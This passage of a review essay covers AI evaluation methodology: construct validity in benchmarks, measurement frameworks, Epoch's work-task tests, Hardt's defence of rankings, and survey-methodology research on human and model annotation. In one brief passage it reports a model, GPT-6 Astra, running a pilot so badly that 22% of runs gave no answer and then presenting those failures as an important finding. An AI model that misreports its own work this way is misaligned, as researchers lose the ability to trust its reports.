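2. **Measure only the phenomenon.** If a model has to answer in a strict format, test whether it can follow the format, so that a formatting mistake doesn't pass for a reasoning mistake.
3. **Choose representative items.** Exam writers who forbid calculators pick convenient numbers, so a score on their questions is poor evidence about inconvenient ones.
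4. **Admit the limits of reused data.** Report how models do on both the old version and the new one.
5. **Prepare for contamination,** which happens when test items get into a model's training data. Keep some items secret, and test for signs that models have seen the others.
6. **Use statistics to compare models.** Report the uncertainty in each score and, where people rated the answers, who they were.
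7. **Analyse the errors.** If models mostly fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, the benchmark is measuring something else.
8. **Justify construct validity.** Give the reasons for each step from the definition to the final claim.

Bean and colleagues demonstrated the list on GSM8K, which does fairly well. Its makers wrote new problems, had people check them, and compared models over several runs. They noticed that arithmetic slips could obscure a model's reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculator into the benchmark so that every model gets the same help. GSM8K's makers also did no error analysis and kept no items secret. When other researchers later wrote similar problems, models scored significantly lower on them, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test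 of primary-school maths, but much less clearly so as a test of "logical reasoning", since the problems also test reading comprehension.

A checklist can improve a benchmark's design but does little to change people's incentives to misuse it. Another review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), lists problems with construct validity among systemic flaws that also include misaligned incentives and gaming of results. A company that wants to top a ranking can game even a well-defined benchmark.

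### From an idea to a number

Defining the phenomenon is the first of the eight recommendations and perhaps the hardest to follow. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) expanded their earlier paper into a procedure for defining the phenomenon. They adapted it from a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measuring disputed ideas such as democracy. The main example in *Position* is an evaluator who wants to know how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups.

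1. **The background concept** is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group. It is too broad to measure, and people disagree about it.
2. **The systematized concept** is an explicit definition that specifies what to look for. The evaluator might choose three groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text as text with dehumanising or offensive associations, or text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This is still too vague, so she consults research in social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for patterns that she can observe in language. They include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and advocating that others treat its members like animals. The number of times each pattern occurs is called an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text.
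3. **The measurement instruments** are the means of counting. The evaluator chooses annotators, writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, trains the annotators and runs a pilot to find out where they disagree. She could also train a classifier.
4. **The measurements** are the numbers she gets when she applies the instruments to the chatbot's actual replies.

If the chatbot writes, "Older workers are dead wood, and they spread through a company like a disease," the reply equates a group with an object once and with a disease once, so it scores 2. Writing the rule down makes it easier to criticise. If every instance adds one point, a reply that uses "dead wood" three times scores 3, while a reply that recommends penning people up like cattle scores 1. Someone may well object that the second reply is worse, and the evaluator could then give the patterns different weights.

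How a text is classified can also depend on how a concept is defined. In the 2024 version of their paper, Wallach and colleagues contrast two ways to understand hate speech, as speech that promotes violence and as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A reply that a certain minority should not be allowed to vote counts under the second definition and probably not under the first. Two evaluators using different definitions could therefore disagree about how hateful a model is even if both counted correctly.

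A sociolinguist can help at the second level by identifying the patterns, and at the third as an annotator skilled at recognising them. Members of the groups can contribute earlier and more often. They can argue about which groups and meanings to include, annotate replies using their own experience, and check the finished definition for gaps. Most of this is possible only if the evaluator writes the definition down separately, because people outside machine learning can challenge very little of a definition that is only implicit in a classifier's code or a scoring script.

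The evaluator also has to decide which replies to measure. A chatbot might produce demeaning text in 0.02% of replies in ordinary use, but in 5% when users try to provoke it. The first figure matters to someone who wants to know what a typical user will see, and the second to an engineer looking for weaknesses to fix. Wallach and colleagues treat this as a separate decision about population and sampling method. Adcock and Collier's framework doesn't cover that decision because social scientists often start with a fixed set of data.

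### Seven kinds of evidence

There is no answer key for demeaning text, so the evaluator can't calculate how accurate her measure is and has to collect several kinds of evidence instead. Wallach and colleagues list seven, and most of the checks below are theirs.

| Validity | What it means | One check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The definition and the instrument look reasonable | Show them to a colleague, who may notice that the patterns leave out common slurs |
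| Content | The definition covers the important parts of the concept, and the instrument matches the definition | Ask people with disabilities what is missing; they may mention the habit of calling them "inspirational" |
| Convergent | Scores agree with those from another sound measure of the same or a similar concept | Compare the annotators' counts with those of a classifier for the same patterns |
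| Discriminant | Scores differ from those for a different concept | Compare them with scores for general hostility on the same replies |
| Predictive | Scores predict something outside the definition | See whether high scores tend to follow requests that mention the three groups |
| Hypothesis | Scores agree with what researchers already know about the concept | See whether demeaning replies are a common source of complaints |
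| Consequential | The measurement and its uses have acceptable effects | Find out whether a filter based on the scores blocks members of these groups who want help writing about their own lives |

Some of these are much stronger evidence than others. Face validity is only an opinion, though asking for it takes little effort. Discriminant validity is easy to misread because a correlation can be too high or too low. If a measure of demeaning text had a correlation of 0.98 with hostility, that would suggest it was just measuring hostility. A correlation near zero would also be suspicious, since much demeaning text is hostile.

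When a check fails, the evaluator needs to know whether the definition or the instrument is at fault. Comparing the benchmark with a classifier for the same patterns helps. Both use the same definition, so if their results disagree, at least one of the instruments must be wrong. If their results agree but neither is related to complaints, the definition is more likely to be the problem, or perhaps people complain about demeaning text less than expected.

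Predictive and hypothesis validity overlap a good deal, and the distinction between them matters little. Consequential validity is more controversial. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that the effects of a test are part of its validity, and psychometricians have disagreed about this ever since. A filter could identify demeaning text perfectly and still harm people through the way a company uses it. An evaluator should want to know about both the filter's accuracy and its effects, whether or not she calls both "validity".

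No number of checks establishes validity permanently. Wallach and colleagues say they have no definite rule for how much evidence is enough, except that important decisions require more. An evaluator has to check again before using an existing instrument for a new purpose.

### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has provided an unusually clear test of predictive validity. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also gives models tasks from its own employees' work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scores the results on the criteria it would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

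In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, none of which met Epoch's standard. The two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly the same index score, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A manager who relied on the index would have had little reason to choose the model that was better at the work.

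The previous versions of the two models had given a different result. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that both averaged 65% on the work tasks. The models in each pair nearly tied on the index, but only the newer pair differed widely on the work tasks. Two pairs are far too few to show how well the index predicts performance at work in general. It may predict this quite well across a wide range of models, since a model from several years ago would presumably do badly on both, and still be little help in choosing between two leading models.

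One possible reason for the gap is that models with similar totals can have different strengths, and an employer may need only some of them. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

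The work test needs checking too. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who did that would have to redo the experiment, however good the rest of the report was. The test also relies on the standards of one small organisation, Epoch.

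How much this matters depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), another framework based on psychometrics, has evaluators first decide whether their claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is an outcome they can observe more or less directly, such as whether Epoch would accept a model's chart. Epoch's test is close to ideal for that claim. The claim that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general is about a construct, and supporting it would require showing that the 11 tasks represent office work, which Epoch didn't choose them to do.

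### Is it worth the trouble?

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they had heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations are flawed but more or less work, and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough now that people use the systems in more and more settings, and that a standard procedure would make it easier to see which results are comparable. They support this mainly by citing other critics. Examples of benchmarks that misled people would be more persuasive, and some exist, such as medical exam scores that barely predicted performance on real hospital cases. But the objection is stronger than they allow, because existing benchmarks do work for some purposes.

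Some engineers say they have no time, budget or desire to talk to social scientists. Wallach and colleagues reply that engineers don't have to, although it would be wise when the stakes are high. They say such conversations are most useful when defining the concept and checking validity. This is sensible advice for a team that can meet an expert only twice, but it is a large concession, because engineers could work through all four levels by themselves and never learn that many disabled people dislike being called "inspirational". The framework gives engineers an opportunity to use other people's expertise but can't replace it. Wallach and colleagues also don't estimate how much time the procedure takes.

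Others object that evaluating AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that these systems do human tasks and affect people, so measuring them is a new kind of social science. That is convincing for demeaning text, but less so for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Their discussion of how to measure whether a model regurgitates its training data is a better answer, because it shows that careful definition is useful even for a fairly technical question that involves little social science. An evaluator still has to decide whether 30 copied tokens (words or parts of words) are enough or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts. These decisions affect disputes about copyright and privacy.

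Testing an instrument against labelled data checks only one narrow kind of validity. The stereotype benchmarks show why this matters. If the annotators had no clear definition of a stereotype, their labels contain the same confusion as the benchmark, and agreement with those labels proves little.

Wallach and colleagues simply accept the last objection, that getting the field to adopt the framework will be a lot of work. They compare the separation of definition from instrument to similar separations that helped computer science, such as the one between a computer's logical structure and its physical construction in IBM's System/360. The comparison is appealing but isn't evidence, and the paper lacks a trial in which some teams design an evaluation with the framework, others design one without it, and someone checks whose results lead to better decisions. They acknowledge that better measurement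 won't automatically improve how people build or regulate AI.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has a different view of what benchmarks are for. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview about his new book, describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but repairable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks and asks why they have still driven so much progress.

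Hardt argues that benchmarks rank models correctly even when the scores themselves mean little. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other collections of images. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the best-known models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures, by contrast, don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

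A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its answer key contains errors. Suppose every item has two possible answers and the key is wrong for a random 10% of items. A model that is really right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and one that is really right 90% of the time scores 82%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still comes first. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group, goes further and reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best plan for a benchmark is to collect a single label for each item. Carroll's formula had led to much the same advice for translation ratings in 1966.

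Koyejo, a Stanford researcher and one of the people behind *Measurement to Meaning*, argues in *Compass and certificate* that Hardt's kind of evidence doesn't conflict with the case for construct validity. Koyejo says that a benchmark can serve as a compass, which tells developers whether they are heading in the right direction, or as a certificate that a model is good enough for some use. When researchers made a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models hardly changed, so the old scores had been a good compass but a poor certificate. A developer who follows a bad compass wastes some of her own time and money, while a bad certificate can harm patients or customers who had no say in the test.

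This settles most of the dispute, but rankings need validity as well. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on the medical exam benchmark but lost to it on the matched hospital cases, so the benchmark did not even rank the two models correctly for hospital work. The ImageNet results are impressive, but they are weak evidence that a ranking on exam questions will hold for conversations with worried patients, because the models in all of them were doing the same kind of task, classifying images.

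Hardt doesn't claim that it will. He thinks language models threaten the rankings too, for three reasons. First, developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, so a weaker model may come out ahead because it has seen more material like the test. Second, evaluators now combine many tasks into one ranking, and that ranking can depend on models nobody cares about. Here is an invented example with four models and three tasks.

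| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | A | B |
| 2nd | B | B | C |
| 3rd | C | D | D |
| 4th | D | C | A |

If the evaluator tests only A and B, A wins two tasks out of three and ranks first. If she adds the weaker models C and D and ranks all four by average win rate, B ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed, because A beats 67% of its opponents on average and B beats 78%. Hardt says that benchmarks with more varied tasks are necessarily more sensitive to this kind of irrelevant change, which is a problem for evaluators who add tasks hoping to measure general ability.

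His third reason is that models are becoming better than the people who evaluate them. Using models as judges is of limited help because they are biased in their own favour. When the judge is no better than the models under test, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same practice material for the task before testing it. This may well produce a fairer ranking, but it measures something slightly different, which is how well each model does after the same preparation. A hospital that will use a chatbot exactly as the company supplies it needs to know how well it does without that extra training. Hardt's method suits a researcher who wants to know which way of building models is better. The choice between testing models with and without the extra training belongs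 at the second of Wallach and colleagues' four levels, where the evaluator says what she is trying to measure.

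## What has survey methodology shown about collecting human judgments?

Once evaluators have defined what they want to measure, they often have to ask people about it. An annotator might read a chatbot's reply and a question such as "Is this reply offensive?", then click on an answer, much as people do when they fill in online questionnaires. Survey methodologists have known for decades that small changes in a question can change the answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

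Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, apply this research to annotation. Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter are survey methodologists, and Barbara Plank is an NLP researcher. They start from a standard account of how a person answers a survey question. Here it is for an annotator who has to say whether a tweet calling a football team "trash" is offensive:

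1. **Comprehension.** She works out what the tweet means and what the researcher means by "offensive".
2. **Retrieval.** She recalls whatever seems relevant, such as the definition in the instructions or how her friends use the word.
3. **Integration.** She combines all this into a judgment, perhaps that the tweet is rude but harmless.
4. **Mapping.** She fits her judgment to the available answers, which may be only "yes" and "no".

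Answering survey questions carefully takes effort, and people often skip some of it. Survey methodologists call it satisficing when someone gives an answer that is just good enough. Eye-tracking studies have found that respondents don't read every option in a list, and other studies have found that they tend not to read instructions or click on definitions. Some say yes to everything or choose the same position all the way down a page. If "yes" brings up more questions, some learn to answer "no", which is called motivated misreporting.

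A survey asks a person many different questions, mostly about herself, and then ends. An annotator answers the same question about one item after another, often until she decides to stop, so boredom may well be a bigger problem in annotation. Survey researchers want to know what share of a population holds an opinion, while NLP researchers usually want labels for training a model or for an answer key. But both need the right people to answer carefully.

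### The tweet before

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) tested these ideas on hate speech in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, published at an HCI conference. They recruited 1,007 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and had them label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They asked the question in three ways, each with and without a "don't know" option, making six versions of the task.

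Annotators' labels depended heavily on which tweets they had already seen. According to the team's slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), annotators who started with less hateful tweets called the middling ones hate speech 51% of the time, compared with 33% for those who started with more hateful tweets. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and it also affected Pfafflin's clarity ratings in 1965.

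The order of the questions mattered too. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they were asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when they were asked about offensive language first. However, annotators could skip the second question by answering "yes" to hate speech in the first version and "no" to offensive language in the second. Motivated misreporting to avoid the second question would therefore have produced a difference in the same direction, and the experiment can't separate it from an effect of order.

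NLP researchers had found order effects independently. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for correlations between successive labels in three existing datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017). They found clear evidence that an item's label depended on the item before it, but a poor item could raise or lower the next rating, so researchers can't simply subtract a standard correction. Annotators sometimes notice the effect themselves. One who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported tending to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

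### Five layouts for 3,000 tweets

Kern's team, which included Eckman, Kreuter and the data scientist Rob Chew, then tested whether task design also affects models trained on the labels. They took 3,000 tweets from an older collection, including some on which the original annotators had agreed and some on which they had not, and ignored the old labels. They recruited 917 people in the US through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read a tutorial with the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received three annotations per layout, 15 in all.

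| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D. Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E. Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

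The hate speech rate ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts, although the tweets and definitions were the same. Layout A had the lowest rates for both labels, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Survey researchers would expect this result, because people who can tick everything that applies tend to choose one or two reasonable options and move on, while separate questions make them consider each option. In layouts D and E, annotators found less of whichever category they looked for on the second pass, perhaps because they were tired.

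A higher rate may not be more accurate, because separate yes/no questions encourage people to pay attention but also encourage those who tend to say yes. The experiment shows that the layout matters, but without an answer key for hate speech, it can't show which layout gave the best labels.

The team then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the labels from each layout. Both models are now outdated choices, and a developer today might well ask a large language model for the labels instead. But the differences in people's answers between layouts don't depend on the models.

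BERT's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, varied modestly, from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that models trained on layout B did better than those trained on layout A on several measures. However, A was slightly ahead on one measure of how well the models rank tweets for hate speech, at 0.806 against 0.803.

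Kern and colleagues also tested every model against labels from each of the five layouts. The most important result for evaluators is that scores on the ranking measure depended more on which layout had produced the test labels than on which had produced the training labels. The same model could look better or worse depending on how the annotators' buttons were arranged. Models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on. The team gave the name "annotation sensitivity" to the effect of data collection methods on the annotations and on the performance and predictions of models trained on them.

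### Advice from people who write questionnaires

Much of what Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend is ordinary good practice in surveys:

- Write instructions and questions at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old, and put definitions in the question itself. OpenAI's labelling screen for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had links or pop-ups for extra information on three of its questions, and many people never open these.
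- Ask about each label separately.
- Show the items to each annotator in a different random order, as Carroll did with his translated sentences. This doesn't remove order effects, but it prevents one order from affecting everyone in the same way.
- Test the wording on a few people, revise it until most of them understand it in the same way, and then run a small pilot.
- Record how long people spend on each screen, and ask those who rush to slow down. In surveys this worked without making people quit.
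- Include some items with known answers, or an instruction such as "Choose yellow below".
- Publish the instructions, the exact wording and information about the annotators.

In surveys, people who see only common examples tend to forget less common cases. Similarly, if guidelines for annotating demeaning text give only comparisons of people to animals as examples, annotators may overlook a patronising remark about an "inspirational" wheelchair user.

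The evidence for this advice is uneven. The 2023 experiment directly supports the claim that asking separate questions changes the labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter know of no research on whether easier wording improves labels, so their recommendation to use it rests only on evidence from surveys. They present many of their ideas as hypotheses for NLP researchers to test. For instance, a "don't know" option might let lazy annotators avoid choosing a label. In the 2022 experiment, however, fewer than 3% of those who had the option chose it, and it didn't change the overall distribution of labels.

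Some of the advice also has drawbacks. Using separate screens can require up to 100 screens for 50 tweets. Random order is incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the item that would improve the model most. The talk *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, 2025) recommends paying people adequately and recruiting many different kinds of annotators, which costs money.

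### Counting some annotators more than once

Even perfectly attentive annotators can give a misleading result through selection bias, which occurs when the same characteristic affects both who takes part and what they answer. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter use the example of a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. She may be more likely than other people to volunteer to label photographs of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in a doubtful photograph.

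A researcher can try to recruit a more varied group of annotators, but many people have no interest in labelling data. She can train annotators to answer alike, but this is expensive and defeats the purpose if she wants to know what people think. Or she can weight the answers, as pollsters do when too few men answer a survey.

Suppose 100 people label a joke. Eighty are young, and 30% of them find it offensive. The other 20 are old, and 50% of them do. The overall rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%, or 34%. In a population split evenly between young and old, it would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50%, or 40%.

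Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, propose to correct such imbalances by copying labels. The team again combined survey methodologists with NLP researchers, including Plank. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators:

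w = P / S

In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the young annotators and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the old ones. Only the ratio matters, so the researcher can multiply both by 1.6 to get 1 and 4. She then keeps one copy of each young annotator's label and four copies of each old annotator's. The dataset now has 160 labels, of which 64, or 40%, are "offensive" (24 from the young annotators and 40 from the old).

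The 60 extra labels contain no new information. A standard survey formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is 160²/400 = 64, so the 100 annotators give about as precise an estimate as 64 annotators sampled in the right proportions. A careless label from one of the 20 older annotators also now counts four times.

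To test PAIR, the team simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people, one more easily offended than the other. They used the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment to set the probabilities of each label, then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on balanced, unbalanced and corrected labels. They measured how closely the model's predicted probabilities matched the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. The match was worse with unbalanced labels, especially when the two types differed more, but corrected labels did about as well as balanced ones.

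Accuracy on the yes/no question hardly changed, and the joke is an example of why this can happen. Whether 34% or 40% of people call it offensive, most don't, so a model that has to answer yes or no gives the same answer. But the difference matters to a platform that wants to hide anything likely to offend more than, say, 35% of its users.

PAIR didn't improve the results for hate speech across all the tweets, possibly because hate speech was rare, but the results were more promising for tweets on which opinion was divided. The simulation also favoured the method, because annotators differed only in the way that the weights corrected. In practice, researchers have to guess which characteristics matter. Suppose 60% of all older people would find the joke offensive, but those who label data online are more tolerant. The true population rate is then 45%, but weighting by age still gives 40%.

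### Which people count?

The formula requires someone to choose the population, and statistics can't settle that choice. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter ask in a footnote whether the population should be the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects, and leave the question for later work. For a filter that removes abuse, these can be quite different groups. If the filter's users are 90% young, the joke's rate is 32%. But if the joke mostly makes fun of old people, a researcher might reasonably give their opinion more weight than their share of the users would.

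For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones. The participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model. They then saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider hid the numerical score so that it wouldn't influence later ratings. The UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census for age, sex and ethnicity.

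Model rankings varied with who took part and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. These models date from 2023, and their rankings no longer matter. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people. Participants also chose what to talk about, so people in two regions may have rated a model on different tasks.

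The team then simulated panels of people who choose one model for everyone. Larger panels usually chose better models for the population, and all-male panels chose worse ones than representative panels did. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that were better on average for the US population than those chosen by representative panels, but worse for people who weren't white. Which panel is better therefore depends on whether the aim is a high average or a fair result for minorities. Even the most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four on the screen, compared with 25% by chance.

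PRISM is more varied than most collections of ratings, but all the participants spoke English and did paid studies on Prolific, and the sample as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated. Matching a sample to the census on three characteristics doesn't make people who take paid online studies typical in other ways.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

Researchers who weight judgments by group assume that annotators from different groups can disagree without either being wrong. NLP researchers traditionally took the majority label as the truth instead and treated the other labels as noise.

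Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google Research, collected enough ratings in *DICES Dataset* to examine disagreement between raters. Instead of the more usual three to five ratings per conversation, they had 123 people in the US judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A second set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the US.

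For the smaller set, the team aimed for equal numbers of people in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. A balanced sample is useful for comparing groups because it includes enough people from small ones. It is less useful for estimating what Americans think on average, unless the researcher weights the groups to match their shares of the population.

Google's safety experts also judged the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the majority's in 34% of cases. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts may have recognised dangers that ordinary people missed, or applied the company's rules more strictly. Majority voting may also exaggerate the difference. If an expert considers a conversation unsafe and 45 of 100 people agree, the majority label is still "safe", so the case counts as a disagreement.

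Aroyo and colleagues prefer to call differences between raters diversity rather than bias, and don't assume that these differences need removing. But they did remove 19 of the 123 raters, mostly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This seems sensible, though a rater could sincerely think every conversation is safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from carelessness and bad task design.

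Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, address this problem with a model borrowed from psychometrics and survey research. In its simpler form, which assumes that each item has one true label, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

Y = μ(*j*) + β(*j*) + ρ(*i*) + σ(*i*, *j*, *t*)

Here μ is the true label, β is error due to the item, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency and σ is what varies from one occasion to the next. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is ambiguous for everyone, so it contributes to β. If an annotator who knows little about medicine twice denies that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures, her error contributes to ρ. If she first says that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and later denies it because she is tired, her error contributes to σ.

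In the extended form, the true label itself can differ between annotators. Chew's team also provides a diagnostic for which form better suits a task. They tried it on data in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and found evidence for every source of variation in their model.

If each annotator labels each item only once, researchers cannot tell a sincere minority opinion from a slip. Asking the same annotator again later helps, because a slip is less likely to recur. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that, in experiments on four NLP tasks, annotators often gave different labels when they labelled the same items again. But an annotator may also give the same answer twice because they misunderstood the instructions, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

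The task can also affect how much people disagree. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 participants who were prompted to draw on their own experience gave harm ratings averaging 3.12, compared with 2.78 for 44 who weren't, and their labels varied more. The prompt raised the average even among people without relevant experience, from 2.68 to 3.08. People with relevant experience who weren't prompted averaged 2.88. Some of the extra variation may come from the prompted group having more ratings per item, about 20 compared with 15. Still, before attributing a difference to annotators' backgrounds, researchers should check whether a small change in the question would produce an equally large one.

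### Can models do the labelling instead?

Many teams start by having a language model suggest each label and a person check it, rather than replace annotators entirely. Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter studied this arrangement in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators checked whether an AI system had copied greenhouse gas figures correctly from tables. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to enter the right ones. The second group made significantly fewer corrections and missed more errors, although the effect was fairly weak.

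People who disliked AI found more of the errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also changed more figures that were already right. More than half of the annotators skipped the questions about their attitudes, so this result may not apply to all of them. Still, satisficing and personal attitudes affected the results even though the task had definite right answers.

Labels still depend on how the question is asked when a language model replaces the human annotator. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) borrowed three checks from survey research. Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then changed the order of the options, moved them within the prompt, or asked what the main contribution was *not*. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, with fewer changes for the larger models. In the rare categories, about half of the labels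 that matched the experts' were unreliable by these checks. A negative question may be harder to answer, so a changed label doesn't always mean that the model was guessing.

The most thorough test so far is from September 2026. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment to seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. The team included Chew, Eckman and Kreuter. They created 12 task designs by combining three choices:

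- The model labelled offensive language first, hate speech first, or each in a separate request.
- It saw one tweet at a time or six.
- It gave only the labels, or also its confidence in them.

The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced nearly 756,000 labels for each of the two categories. The median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 when they repeated the same design with the same model and 0.76 when they changed only the design. Agreement with the majority of the human annotators was 0.54.

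Across all the models and designs, the estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A researcher who ran one setup three times would get nearly the same answer each time and could easily conclude that it was right. She would miss the variation between setups, which Reiter's team call instrument uncertainty. If she accounted only for which tweets happened to be sampled, she would report a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points for offensive language. Including the variation between runs, designs and models raises that margin to 12.8 points. The margin for hate speech, with the same variation included, is 17.7 points.

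Reiter and colleagues also express this as a design effect, the total variance divided by the variance from sampling tweets alone. It was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. The design effect depends on the number of tweets, so these values are less alarming than they look and harder to interpret than the margins of error. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, the sampling variance would be ten times larger, and the same instrument uncertainty would give a design effect of about 8.6 for offensive language.

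Models were more sensitive to the design than people were, but how much more depends on which designs are compared. Across all 12 designs, the models' rates had a standard deviation of 5.6 points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 across the five human layouts. Six of the 12 designs asked models to state their confidence, which no human annotator had to do. Across the other six, which still differed from the human layouts, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones.

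The effects also differed in direction. Asking about both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at once raised the hate speech rate in three models and lowered it in four. This makes it doubtful that models satisfice in a similar way to tired respondents. Researchers also can't use a pilot study with people to predict how a particular model will respond, and they can't learn much about one model by testing another.

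A researcher also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to find the unstable labels. Asking for confidence raised the offensive language rate by 2.3 points, and showing six tweets at once lowered the models' confidence on the same tweets by 6.6 points. Reiter and colleagues argue that confidence mainly reflects whether a model would give the same label again. Their calibration figures don't clearly support this, because confidence matched agreement with another design slightly better than agreement with another run. It matched agreement with human annotators much less closely.

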